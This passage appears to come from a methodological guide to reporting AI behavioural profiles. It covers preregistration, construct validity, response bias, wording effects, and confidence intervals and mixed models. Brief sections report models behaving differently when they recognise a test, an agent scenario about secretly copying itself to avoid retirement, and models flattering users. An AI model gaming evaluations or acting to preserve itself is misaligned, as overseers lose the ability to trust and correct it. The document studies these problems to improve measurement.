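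Researchers can choose which robustness analyses to report, just as they can choose which original result to report. Vaccaro points out that a team which commits to three models and reports all three gives much stronger evidence than a team which tests six and reports the three that "worked". Researchers who did not preregister cannot make that commitment in advance, but they can come closer by running every combination of the choices they mention in the paper, which leaves them no subset to pick. Even then, the nine versions all use the same 100 dilemmas, so if the medical dilemmas happen to suit the closed models, all nine results will agree and be misleading.

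Vaccaro also recommends a separate preregistered study when an exploratory result seems worth confirming. She argues that honest labelling helps the original finding too, because a surprising result is more credible if researchers report it as a surprise and later confirm it than if they present it ambiguously, as though they had predicted it.

### Older models from psychology

In 2012, the psychologists Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn proposed a 21-word declaration for researchers to include in their papers. In it, researchers state that they report how they determined their sample size, all data exclusions, all manipulations and all measures. They can make this declaration without having preregistered the study, but anyone who has hidden some of this information must either omit the declaration or lie.

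Most of the declaration carries over to AI models. The sample size becomes the number of dilemmas and responses, the manipulations become the wordings and system prompts, and the measures become the scoring rules. The declaration doesn't naturally cover models that the researchers tested and left out, or prompts that they discarded during development. Each needs its own line, because it is so easy to try another model or prompt.

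Journals have also created formats for exploratory work. *Cortex*, a journal about the brain and behaviour, introduced registered reports in 2013 and later added Exploratory Reports, a type of article for studies with open questions and no firm predictions. Researchers who use this format do not have to invent a hypothesis to get published, which removes one of the main temptations to present a discovery as a prediction.

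At the lowest level of the 2025 Transparency and Openness Promotion guidelines, a journal only requires authors to state whether they registered the study. The guidelines treat the study protocol and the analysis plan as separate items, so a team with a private plan and no registration can report exactly that.

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) proposes three categories of accepted papers on language technology: preregistered confirmatory work, unregistered work that its authors explicitly mark as exploratory, and unregistered work without such a mark. It would require registration only for confirmatory studies in which a false result could do serious harm, for example in medical or legal applications. This would spare most researchers the paperwork, but most papers could remain unmarked, and their readers would be no better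 informed than the readers of the 115 statistics articles.

### Is the distinction itself sound?

The labels are based on the assumption that it matters whether a hypothesis came before or after the data. In *Arrested Theory Development* (2021), the psychologists Szollosi and Donkin reject this assumption and call the distinction between exploratory and confirmatory research misguided. They argue that evidence supports a theory when the theory could not easily have been adjusted to fit the opposite result, regardless of when the researcher thought of it.

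The two stories about medical dilemmas, one for each possible result, illustrate their point, because registering either story in advance would not have made it a better theory.

This is a strong argument about theories, but many behavioural profiles contain no theory. A researcher who reports that model D gives in more often at work is describing a pattern. To judge whether it arose by chance, readers need to know how many other patterns the researcher looked at. Szollosi and Donkin give a good reason not to treat a registered hypothesis as well founded, but this does not make the count of attempts less useful.

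Another objection is that the line is hard to draw. Søgaard and colleagues attribute it to Mark Rubin, who asks what to call a hypothesis that a researcher finds in the older literature after seeing the results. Someone proposed it before the data existed, but the researcher chose it because it fitted the results. The problem is serious for AI models, because there are now so many papers about their behaviour that a researcher can find a precedent for almost any result.

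Søgaard and colleagues present their discussion as a dialogue between two invented philosophers, Zeny, who favours preregistration, and Socart, who doubts it. In response to Rubin's problem, Zeny says that researchers who consider their work exploratory should also cite the hypotheses that would have explained a different result. This is useful and takes little effort. If the literature supports the opposite finding equally well, readers will see that the precedent is weak evidence for the reported one.

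Socart also argues that preregistration is hard to apply to data that already exist. In his example, Hippocrates has two hypotheses about ten wounded soldiers, examines them, sees that only one hypothesis fits, and registers that one. Zeny replies that researchers should register before they collect data. Socart accepts this but says that it would allow only one preregistered study per dataset, and few papers on language technology introduce a new dataset. This objection is weaker for behavioural profiles than for most research, because a team can write new dilemmas and collect new responses in a day. It still applies to anyone who runs a published benchmark whose results are widely known.

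Another worry is that if registration becomes a badge of quality, supervisors may steer students towards safe hypotheses that are easy to register, and away from open-ended work. In Socart's example, researchers studying a multilingual language model discovered, among other things, that knowledge transferred best between languages with similar structures. He doubts that they could have listed the relevant dimensions in advance. Zeny answers that such a study would not need to be registered. Vaccaro adds that registration allows unplanned discoveries, as long as researchers report them as unplanned.

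Herrmann and colleagues approach the matter from the other side in *Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning* (2024). They argue that researchers present most empirical work in machine learning as confirmatory when it is really exploratory, and that the field should recognise exploratory work as valuable in its own right. Herrmann is also one of the researchers behind the survey of statistics articles, which develops the argument for studies that introduce a new method. Lange and colleagues hold that such studies can rarely confirm anything about the method, for three reasons:

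- There is no earlier evidence on which to base a precise hypothesis.
- The creators want their method to do well, and they know it better than the alternatives.
- They have often tuned it on the same data that they then use to evaluate it.

In their survey, 92% of the articles evaluated a method that the same article had introduced.

Many behavioural profiles are in this position, because their publishers also designed the test. By the standard of Lange and colleagues, a first profile from a new test would be exploratory even if its makers had registered every analysis. This standard is stricter than one based only on timing, and it may be too strict for a simple descriptive claim, such as the rate at which a model refused a fixed set of requests. But it is a good reason to include in the label who designed the test and whether they have an interest in any of the models.

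These criticisms therefore weaken the case for labelling studies "exploratory" or "confirmatory" more than the case for reporting the information behind the label. A reader who agrees with Szollosi and Donkin can ignore the word "exploratory" and still use the number of attempts, the list of dropped models and the dates.

### Two ways to misuse the labels

Labelling a study exploratory lowers the confidence that readers should place in its conclusions, but it does not excuse poor reporting. In Lange and colleagues' comparison, both exploratory and confirmatory research need transparent reporting and reproducible computations to the same high degree, although confirmatory research needs far more advance planning. An exploratory study should therefore still include complete prompts, published code and a list of abandoned versions, even though researchers may feel that preliminary work does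 not need them.

A related misuse is to label a study exploratory and then give firm advice based on it. Lange and colleagues quote a reply to the argument that simulation studies in statistics need less rigour because they belong to an early, exploratory stage of research. The reply is that researchers run and report many of these studies with the explicit goal of recommending methods to others. In the invented study, the equivalent would be to find a difference in medical dilemmas through an unplanned comparison and then tell hospitals to choose a closed model.

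Researchers can also relabel a failed test as exploratory. Søgaard and colleagues describe two researchers, Ann and Bob, who both expect one technique to beat its rivals but find that another does better. Ann publishes the result as though she had expected it, and Bob looks for other datasets until his favourite wins. Zeny suggests that Ann's work should count as exploratory, and Søgaard and colleagues conclude that preregistration must allow such reclassification. This is a legitimate use of the label, provided that Ann also reports that her prediction failed. If she mentions only the new finding, she hides a negative result.

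The opposite misuse is to try several versions of a study in private and then register the one that worked. Vaccaro's registration form includes questions about earlier trials, which are meant to prevent this. She thinks a dated record makes lying riskier, especially when researchers also share their raw outputs. Researchers who know that a design will need adjusting can register the rule for adjusting it. In her example, a team commits in advance to giving the model 500 more tokens (short pieces of text) of context if its accuracy in a pilot falls below 20%.

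Wu and Shi show what registering an analysis after a pilot can achieve when researchers are open about it. They developed their measurements on one set of 200 simulated respondents per condition, froze the code, registered the analysis and ran it on new respondents. The new results matched the pilot to within 0.02. This is limited confirmation, because the new respondents differed from the old ones only in details such as age, gender and student status. The model, the whistleblowing story, the twelve questions and the 70 events used to calibrate the measurements stayed the same. Wu and Shi note that the measurement is deterministic for a given prompt and that the respondents' details contribute little variation.

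A close match was therefore likely whether or not the finding would hold for another story. The second run protects against an analysis that happened to suit the first set of respondents. The intervals also allow for the choice of the 70 events, because Wu and Shi recomputed the results on random resamples of them. Neither step accounts for the choice of story. A precise label for this part of the study would be "registered after a pilot with the same model, story and questions, and confirmed on new simulated respondents".

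## When does a profile describe the model and not the test?

If a model agrees with forty of fifty statements about worrying, a researcher can truthfully report that number. Calling the model anxious is a different claim, and it may be false, because a model that agrees with most statements on any subject would have given the same answers. Preregistering the study or labelling it exploratory would not reveal this mistake, because the mistake is in inferring a trait from the answers.

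Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2027) treats it as an argument that researchers must make for each interpretation of a score. Evidence that a questionnaire works for people does not show that it works for language models, because a model may reach the same score for different reasons. Psychologists look for five kinds of evidence, which would apply to the invented honesty study as follows.

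| Kind of evidence | What researchers ask | In the invented study |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the items cover the whole quality? | Dilemmas that all concern missing caveats would cover only one kind of honesty |
| Response process | Do the answers come about in the way the interpretation assumes? | A model that misses the conflict follows the instruction without preferring dishonesty |
| Internal structure | Do items that should go together do so? | Models that are more honest about medicine should also be more honest about money |
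| Relations to other measures | Does the score go with the things it should go with? | Models with high scores should also report their own mistakes when they carry out tasks |
| Consequences | What happens when people use the score? | A hospital might choose a model because of it |

Lin notes that studies of language models often lack this evidence and rely on the fact that the answers look right.

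### Trait or response bias?

A response bias is a tendency to choose one end of a scale, or one labelled option, whatever the item says. Meyer and colleagues tried to measure how much of the difference between models' psychological profiles comes from such biases. They treated each of their 56 models as one test-taker and compared the models with 20,993 people who had answered the same 300-item personality questionnaire. It covers five traits, including neuroticism, a tendency to worry and become upset. They also used 24 scales and tasks on risk-taking, which 1,507 people had completed. Counting each personality trait separately, they used 29 instruments.

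Their method needs two kinds of item. Agreeing with a forward-worded item, such as "I worry about things", indicates more of the trait. Agreeing with a reverse-worded item, such as "I keep my cool", indicates less of it. Meyer and colleagues write an answer x as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε,

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's level of the trait, b is the response bias and ε is random noise. The sign k is +1 for a forward-worded item and −1 for a reverse-worded one. Over many items the noise averages out, which leaves

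- average answer to forward-worded items: θ + b
- average answer to reverse-worded items: 2m − θ + b.

More of the trait raises the forward average and lowers the reverse average, whereas more bias raises both.

Two items are enough to show the difference between a trait and a response bias. Two hypothetical models, P and Q, answer without noise on a scale from 1 to 5 with a midpoint of 3. P has a high level of worry (θ = 4) and no bias (b = 0). Q has an average level of worry (θ = 3) but shifts every answer one point towards agreement (b = 1).

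| | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" | Estimated trait | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 2 | 3 + (4 − 2)/2 = 4 | (4 + 2)/2 − 3 = 0 |
| Q | 4 | 4 | 3 + (4 − 4)/2 = 3 | (4 + 4)/2 − 3 = 1 |

A test containing only "I worry about things" would give both models a 4 and make them look equally anxious. A test containing only "I keep my cool" would separate them, but it would make Q look calm, which is also wrong. Q's 4 becomes a 2 when the researcher reverses the scale so that a high number means more worry. Someone who knew about Q's bias could produce either profile by choosing the items.

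The same reasoning works for a whole group of respondents. The correlation between their forward and reverse averages, ρ, will be negative if they differ mainly in the trait, which moves the two averages in opposite directions, and positive if they differ mainly in bias, which moves them together. The covariance of the two averages is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. If trait and bias are independent, the share of the variation that comes from bias is (1 + ρ)/2.

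For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models, so bias accounted for 9% of the variation between people and 84% of the variation between models. Across all five traits, the ranges were 9 to 16% for people and 81 to 90% for models. Five models gave the same number to every item, but the correlations among models stayed positive when Meyer and colleagues left those five out.

A model's bias towards one end of a scale can also make a poor test look good. Psychologists often use Cronbach's alpha to check whether a test's items agree with each other, and values above about 0.8 normally count as good. The models' alphas were between 0.85 and 0.96 on tests with few or no reverse-worded items, but fell to around zero or below on balanced tests. A high alpha on an unbalanced test may therefore show only that the model's bias is consistent. Tasks that asked the models to choose between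 gambles had the same problem, since a model can favour the option labelled "B".

Meyer and colleagues then built two profiles of each respondent, one from forward-worded items and one from reverse-worded items. The average person's two profiles were nearly the same, while the models' two profiles, including those of Claude Opus and GPT-5.4, differed much more from each other.

### How far the finding reaches

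Only ten of the 56 models were proprietary, which is too few to analyse separately with the usual statistical tests. Their average bias across the instruments was 0.23, compared with 0.48 for the open-weight models and 0.09 for the average person. The figure of 81 to 90% therefore mostly describes open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The share among the strongest commercial models could be quite different.

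The percentages are also shares of the differences between models, so a group of models with almost identical traits would show a high share of bias even if each model's bias were slight. The tests covered only personality and risk, and Meyer and colleagues always took the model's most likely answer. They doubt that sampling answers instead would change much, but they did not test it.

They conclude in their abstract that the profiles are not "properties of the models themselves". This is too strong in one respect, because they found that each model's bias was fairly stable within the same kind of instrument. A lasting tendency to agree is a property of a model, though not the one the questionnaire is meant to measure. They warn in their discussion against concluding that models have no dispositions at all.

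### Repeatability is not validity

Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) seem to find the opposite in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*. They gave nine models seven questionnaires with 157 items in all, five times in Chinese and five times in English. They trained classifiers on four of the runs and used them to identify which model had produced the fifth. The best classifiers were right 81 to 84% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Classifiers trained only on English answers identified the model behind up to 78% of the Chinese ones, and those trained only on Chinese answers reached up to 73% on the English ones. The profiles were repeatable and differed enough between models to usually identify which one had answered.

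Both studies can be right. Model Q in the example above would give the same two 4s every time, so a classifier could easily recognise it, although its answer about worrying is not reliable evidence of whether it worries. A classifier needs only some stable difference to identify a model, and that difference can be a bias.

A test can be perfectly reliable and measure the wrong thing. Lin gives the example of a clinical thermometer in boiling water. It shows the highest number on its scale every time, so you learn little about how hot the water is. Reliability is still necessary, because noise hides real relationships. The correlation between a test and anything else cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability, so a reliability of 0.40 caps it at about 0.63.

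Shao and colleagues say the construct validity of human questionnaires is provisional for AI, and they describe their profiles as response signatures, not personalities. Most of their nine models were commercial, and Meyer and colleagues found less bias in commercial models, so part of the signature may well reflect real differences in what the models tend to say about themselves. The classification results cannot show how large that part is.

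One check is whether different tests of related qualities agree. Coppolillo and Ferrara (2026), in *MOSAIC*, gave three models nine questionnaires, five times each. The models' moral scores barely changed between runs, but the expected relationships between questionnaires were often missing or reversed. Scores for egalitarianism on one questionnaire correlated negatively with scores for equality on another. Models that more strongly supported some groups dominating others tended to score higher on caring, whereas people who do so tend to score lower. Scores that are repeatable but not valid would produce this pattern. However, with only three models, one unusual model can reverse a correlation, and five nearly identical runs add little information. Coppolillo and Ferrara say they ran the experiment to validate the benchmark, not to draw general conclusions about models.

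### What models say about themselves and what they do

A more demanding check compares a model's questionnaire answers with its behaviour. In *Your LLM, Your Style*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,200 scenarios covering 20 behavioural patterns, such as being organised or taking financial risks. Each scenario offered two sensible courses of action, so the model could not simply pick the respectable one. They then compared how often each model chose a given behaviour with its questionnaire score for the same pattern.

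The average gap was 22.7 percentage points, and in a fifth of the comparisons it was at least 40. The gap was widest for acting rashly when upset, at 47.5 points on average. Models often claimed to do this more than they did in the scenarios.

Part of the gap between self-ratings and behaviour may come from the scales. A model that rates itself 4 out of 5 for being organised scores 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. If it then chooses the organised option every time, it scores 100 for behaviour, so the gap is 25 points even though the two results are consistent. Gaps of 40 points or more are harder to explain this way.

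Liu and colleagues also found that behaviour depends on the model's role. They placed each model in four roles: deciding for itself, advising a user on everyday life, advising on a task and carrying out a task. Profiles were very stable within a role, with a correlation of 0.93 between two halves of the scenarios. Between roles, the correlation averaged 0.76 and was as low as 0.37 in one case. For a given model and behaviour, the gap between the roles with the highest and lowest rates averaged 23.4 points. An accurate profile of a model as an adviser may therefore be a poor guide to how it behaves when carrying out a task. The models were all open-weight and from older families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2), so the gaps may differ in size for current systems.

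Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, had 22 models rate themselves on 464 pairs of opposites, such as cruel and kind. They argue that models' claims to be precise conflict with their tendency to make up facts, and that their claims to be kind conflict with their tendency to flatter. This comparison is looser than Liu and colleagues', because a rating for kindness and a rate of flattery have no common scale. But it raises the possibility that a model that describes itself as kind may be repeating what its training rewarded, since developers train models to be helpful and honest.

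Even scenarios are only text about a situation. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such tests provide little evidence about agents, which are models connected to software that lets them use tools and act over many steps. In their example of a questionnaire item, the model reads that its company will retire it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and it must say whether it will. An agent in that position would instead receive lunch plans from a chat channel, a fire safety policy, a list of files and a cheerful email mentioning tomorrow's update. It would have to work out that the email concerned its own replacement, and nobody would offer it the option of copying itself.

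They identify four differences between answering a questionnaire and acting as an agent: the input the model receives, the actions it can take, whether its surroundings respond, and how the software around it organises its reasoning and memory. They also cite studies in which models that usually refused harmful requests in a chat often carried them out as agents. They concede that the evidence is preliminary and that it is still unknown how far questionnaire answers carry over to agents.

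The invented study can report that model D gave in to the user more often in written dilemmas, but it provides no evidence about what model D would do if it had access to a company's email.

### Small changes in wording

A profile also fails to describe the model if it changes when researchers rephrase the questions. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) reran an experiment in which language models decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. When they changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the models often reversed their preferences. They also found that the original items did not spread the two kinds of victim evenly across the labels. If "Case 1" is usually the option that saves the young, a model that favours "Case 1" will appear to favour the young. After Oh and Demberg balanced the items, several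 apparent preferences disappeared.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes presenting every pair of options in both orders as standard practice. Averaging the results cancels a preference for one position, but it can also hide that preference, since a model that always picks the first option will score 50%, just like a model that finds the choice difficult. Researchers should therefore report the results for each order as well as the average.

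The effect of a change in wording has to be judged against how often a model contradicts itself on identical text. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) altered 2,939 personal disputes from an online forum without changing the underlying conflict. Superficial edits reversed 7.5% of the judgements, which means little because the models disagreed with themselves in 4 to 13% of cases when they judged the same text again. Retelling the dispute from another point of view reversed 24.3%, well above that range. Such a reversal is not always an error, because the narrator can affect what a reader infers, but a profile based on first-person accounts may not hold for third-person ones.

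Adding the word "not" can change the results. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, worded once as "They should" do something and once as "They should not". Small open-weight models endorsed the action 24% of the time with the positive wording and up to 100% with negated wordings. A model that tends to reject any statement would produce this kind of swing if rejecting "They should not" counts as endorsing the action. Commercial models were mostly steadier, but agreement between models still fell from 73% to 59%.

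Removing this kind of inconsistency does not make a test valid. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model before and after further training. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 14.3% of ambiguous dilemmas before the training and 6.6% after. However, the model sided with whoever was telling the story about as often (45.3% of cases before, 44.0% after), and it accepted the user's framing slightly more often.

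### When the model recognises the test

Models may behave better when they recognise that they are being tested, as people often do when they know someone is watching. The ability to recognise that an interaction belongs to a test is called evaluation awareness. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for it in six open-weight models by testing whether the models' internal activity separated benchmark questions from real users' messages. They measured the separation with AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Each model's best layer scored above 0.7, although some layers scored below chance.

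A judge model found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses, and the internal signal barely helped predict which responses would contain such a sign. If a model never writes "this looks like a test", researchers cannot conclude that it failed to notice.

It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), one study found that adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. Another found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. The studies measured different outcomes, so both results may be correct. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) recommends distinguishing between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it.

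Evaluators already treat this as a practical problem. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

### Can a measured propensity predict behaviour elsewhere?

The best answer to these doubts would be a score from one test that predicts what a model does in another. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, who developed the two-sided curve for propensities, report evidence of this kind. For each of four tendencies, including risk aversion, they wrote about 250 easy multiple-choice questions. They then used system prompts to push twelve models in seven steps from one extreme to the other. In most cases, the measured score had a correlation of 0.9 or more with the prompted level.

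This meets one of Lin's requirements, that a change in the quality being measured should change the score. It is weaker evidence than it appears, because telling a model to take risks in a system prompt also tests how well the model follows instructions.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues next trained a statistical predictor to identify which of 360 new questions a model would get right. Half of the questions had no answer in the accompanying text, so a model that tends to answer when it does not know would do badly on them. A predictor that used only the abilities each question required had an average AUROC of 0.67 to 0.69. Adding a rating of how strongly the question invited answering without knowing raised the AUROC by about 0.02. They repeated the comparison on six existing benchmarks not designed to measure propensities. On benchmarks the predictor had not been trained on, adding the propensity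 ratings improved the AUROC by 0.019 on average, and the improvement held for ten of twelve models. On benchmarks it had been trained on, there was no significant gain.

The results suggest that propensities have some influence on performance outside the test that measured them. The effect is small, and most of the models in the 360-question test had system prompts that exaggerated the tendency. The added information also described the questions, not the models. Each predictor covered one model under one prompt, so the model's propensity score was the same for every question and could not have improved the predictions. Whether a published profile score would predict what a model does in a new setting remains largely untested.

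### What to disclose

A report that names a trait should first say where the items came from, whether the models could have seen them in training, and how many items point in each direction. In the invented study, the honest response to every dilemma might be to add an unwanted caveat, so a model that habitually adds caveats would score as honest. The researchers could write further dilemmas in which this habit leads to a dishonest answer. For example, a company that sells water filters might ask for a paragraph warning that a town's tap water is unsafe, when tests show that it is safe. An honest model would do well on both kinds of dilemma, but a merely cautious one only on the first. The report should give the results for each kind separately.

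The report should give the complete prompts and the order and labels of any options. It should show the difference between wordings alongside how often each model's ten responses to the same wording differed, so that readers can see whether the wording mattered. It should also count unanswered items separately for each model.

The report should also say whether the researchers checked the profile against the models' behaviour. For example, they could give each model access to a simulated company's sales figures, instruct it to write and send the board a report that hides a loss, and see whether the ranking of the models stays the same. Where a provider shows a model's reasoning, the report can state how often the reasoning mentioned a test, which gives a minimum estimate of how often the model recognised that it was being tested.

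Finally, the main claim should include the conditions of the test. "Model D is less honest than model B" contains none of them. A better version would be:

*In 100 written dilemmas, each sent as a single message in two wordings to models without tools, model D followed the user's instruction at the expense of honesty more often than model B did.*

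## How should the numbers and their uncertainty be reported?

A claim that one model chose honesty more often than another should include the size of the difference and its margin of error. In the invented study, model A chose honesty in 62% of its responses to the first wording, and model B in 55%. Each figure comes from 1,000 responses, ten to each of the 100 dilemmas.

### Three intervals for one percentage

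Researchers usually give the margin as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that includes the true value in 95% of studies. For 1,000 independent yes-or-no results, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000), or about 0.015. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 3 points either way, so the interval for A's 62% runs from 59% to 65%.

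But A's responses are not independent, because ten come from each dilemma. The researchers can instead calculate A's honesty rate for each dilemma and treat those 100 rates as the sample. Suppose the rates have a standard deviation of 0.40, because A is nearly always honest in some dilemmas and rarely honest in others. The standard error is then 0.40/√100 = 0.04, and the margin is about 8 points.

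A third interval covers only the randomness in A's responses to these 100 dilemmas. The variance of a single response, 0.62 × 0.38 ≈ 0.236, is the variance between dilemmas plus the variance within them. The variance of the 100 rates, 0.40² = 0.16, is the variance between dilemmas plus a tenth of the variance within them, since each rate averages ten responses. Solving the two equations gives a variance of about 0.152 between dilemmas and 0.084 within them. The standard error is √(0.084/1,000) ≈ 0.009, and the margin is about 1.8 points.

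| Margin for A's 62% | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| ±8 points | How often would A choose honesty in new dilemmas of the same kind? |
| ±1.8 points | How often would A choose honesty if the researchers ran these 100 dilemmas again? |
| ±3 points | Neither. It would suit 1,000 different dilemmas with one response each |

Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the first approach, which treats the questions as a sample from a larger population, and warns against pooling repeated answers. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of pooling on 16 models that each tried 99 programming problems five times. The pooled intervals were about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for those 99 problems.

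A behavioural profile usually needs the ±8, because readers want to know about the model's tendencies beyond the test. Even this margin is a little too narrow. The researchers wrote the dilemmas themselves rather than sampling them at random, so the margin doesn't account for kinds of dilemma they didn't think of.

Collecting more responses per dilemma would hardly narrow the margin. It is 7.8 points with ten responses per dilemma, and would be about 9.5 with one and 7.6 with an unlimited number. Writing 300 more dilemmas would cut it to about 4. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three repeats per problem are enough to estimate how much of the variation is between responses to the same problem, and they recommend spending the rest of the budget on new problems.

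If the researchers had produced the 100 dilemmas by varying 20 templates, the effective sample would be closer to 20. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test that asks many questions about each passage. The two wordings of a dilemma also form a group, so the researchers should average the results from the two wordings before calculating a combined interval.

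The 1.96 formula is also unreliable for rare behaviour. If a model never lies in 100 dilemmas, the standard deviation of its results is zero, so the formula gives a margin of error of zero. But a model that lies in 3% of dilemmas would also tell no lies in 100 dilemmas about 5% of the time. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that such formulas usually understate uncertainty in tests with fewer than a few hundred items, and provide software for alternative methods.

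### Comparing A with B

If B's rates vary as much as A's, B's interval runs from 47% to 63% and overlaps A's, which runs from 54% to 70%. Overlap is a poor way to compare models that answered the same items, but readers often conclude from it that the data cannot separate two models. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department (ISED), rightly says that almost every evaluation should have intervals, but it encourages this reading with an example of scores of 83 and 87 out of 100.

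Models A and B faced the same dilemmas, and a dilemma with a high rate for one model probably has a high rate for the other. Researchers can remove this shared variation by subtracting B's rate from A's on each dilemma. The 100 differences average 7 percentage points. If their standard deviation is 30 points, the standard error is 30/√100 = 3 points, and the interval runs from about 1 to 13 points. Without the pairing, it would run from about −4 to 18.

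However, A and B are one of 15 possible pairs among six models. Even if all six would choose honesty equally often across all dilemmas of this kind, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 5 points between the highest and lowest scores. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% risk of a false positive by 15, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to about 2.94. The interval widens to −2 to 16 points, so the data no longer rule out a difference of zero.

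Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six open models on the same 1,497 questions. The best and worst were 5.3 points apart. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and three did after it.

The correction also depends on counting every comparison the researchers made. If they looked at both wordings separately, they made 30 comparisons, and if they also looked by topic, they made hundreds.

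The second wording reverses the order of A and B:

| | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording one | 62% | 55% | +7 points |
| Wording two | 51% | 57% | −6 points |
| Both wordings | 56.5% | 56% | +0.5 points |

It would be misleading to publish only the first row, and almost as misleading to publish only the last, which hides the fact that rephrasing the dilemmas cost A 11 points and gained B 2. The researchers could write:

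*In the first wording, model A chose honesty in 62% of responses and model B in 55%. In the second wording, the figures were 51% and 57%. Averaged over both, they were 56.5% and 56%. Our data do not show which model would choose honesty more often in new dilemmas of this kind.*

They may also write that A was more honest than B on these 100 dilemmas in the first wording. If B's rates vary as much as A's, the margin for that narrower claim is about 2.6 points, or 4 after the correction. They should not write that A and B are equally honest, because the margin around the half-point gap could be up to 6 points either way.

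### Mixed models

A mixed model is a statistical model that estimates the differences between AI models and the variation between items together. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026; NIST AI 800-3) proposes this approach and applies it to 22 AI models on three benchmarks. The report uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on a fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" for performance on all similar questions. These correspond to the ±1.8 and the ±8, respectively.

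For the invented study, a simple version would be

log(p / (1 − p)) = μ + α + δ.

Here p is the probability that a particular model chooses honesty in a particular dilemma. The left-hand side is the log-odds, which can take any value, whereas p must stay between 0 and 1. On the right, μ is the overall level, α is the model's tendency towards honesty and δ is how much the dilemma favours honesty. The researchers estimate a separate α for each of the six models. They treat the δs as random draws from a bell-shaped distribution and estimate its spread. They treat the ten repeats as tosses of a coin that lands on honesty with probability p.

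This splits the variation into three parts: differences between models (the αs), differences between dilemmas (the spread of the δs) and inconsistency within a dilemma (the coin tosses). The earlier calculation for model A roughly estimated the last two, with about 64% of the variance between dilemmas and 36% within them.

Separating variation between questions from variation across repeats of the same question can reveal differences that averages hide. NIST's summary, *New Report*, describes two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, the models were consistent when they repeated a question but did much better on some questions than others. On judging whether arguments were logically valid, they did about equally well across questions but were less consistent when they repeated one. In a behavioural profile, the first pattern would mean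 that the results depend mostly on which dilemmas were chosen, and the second that the model often answers the same dilemma differently.

Keller and colleagues found that mixed models gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to plain averages, with narrower intervals. The extra precision comes from extra assumptions. The simple version above assumes that:

- the dilemmas' effects follow a bell curve
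- repeats are independent once the model and dilemma are fixed
- a model that is more honest than another in one dilemma is more honest by the same amount, in log-odds, in all of them.

The last assumption is false in the invented study, where the ranking of A and B reverses between wordings. The researchers would need to add terms for each combination of model and wording and for each combination of model and dilemma. *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, a 2026 analysis of automatic grading, reports that statistical models without enough of these terms can lead to overly optimistic conclusions. Even with the extra terms, two wordings are too few to estimate how much results would vary across wordings in general.

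Two reasonable methods can also disagree about borderline results. In Mandujano Reyes's data, the difference between one pair of models was significant after correction with paired tests, but just missed the cut-off of 0.0033 with a mixed model (p = 0.0034). A team that uses a mixed model should therefore publish its formula and assumptions, and report the plain averages beside the mixed model's estimates.

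### Showing every specification

A specification is one complete set of choices about models, prompts, settings, scoring and analysis. In a multiverse analysis, researchers run every defensible specification. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes four steps: list the decisions that could have gone differently, find legitimate alternatives for each, remove combinations that make no sense, and analyse the rest. A specification curve plots the results from smallest to largest, usually above a grid that shows which choices produced each one.

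The specifications for comparing A and B could be the same nine combinations of wording and scoring rule as in the topic tests. If the scoring rule changes the result by no more than a point, the curve will have three steps, near −6, 0.5 and 7 points, and the grid will show that the wording causes them. The median of the nine results would be about half a point, so reporting only the median would hide the six results near −6 and 7.

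Linde and colleagues reanalysed a study that linked countries' trade with China to how much their media wrote about it. They varied six decisions, which gave 144 combinations. Every combination gave a positive estimate, as in the original study, but some of the intervals included zero. They also recommend reporting combinations that fail to run. In a test of AI models, a combination might fail because a model returns errors when the system prompt is long.

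Linde and colleagues point out that choosing the specifications for a specification curve adds another researcher degree of freedom, so they advise registering the most important combinations in advance. A researcher can make a result look more robust by adding near-duplicates of the specifications that support it, so "eight of nine analyses agree" is not a probability. Balaji and colleagues cite a warning that a multiverse of unjustified alternatives can become an analytic "black hole".

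The curve also omits choices that nobody listed. According to Balaji and colleagues, when Bertran and colleagues sorted the decisions their AI analysts made, about a third of the 1,120 recovered items did not fit their prepared list.

### Intervals and effect sizes without tests

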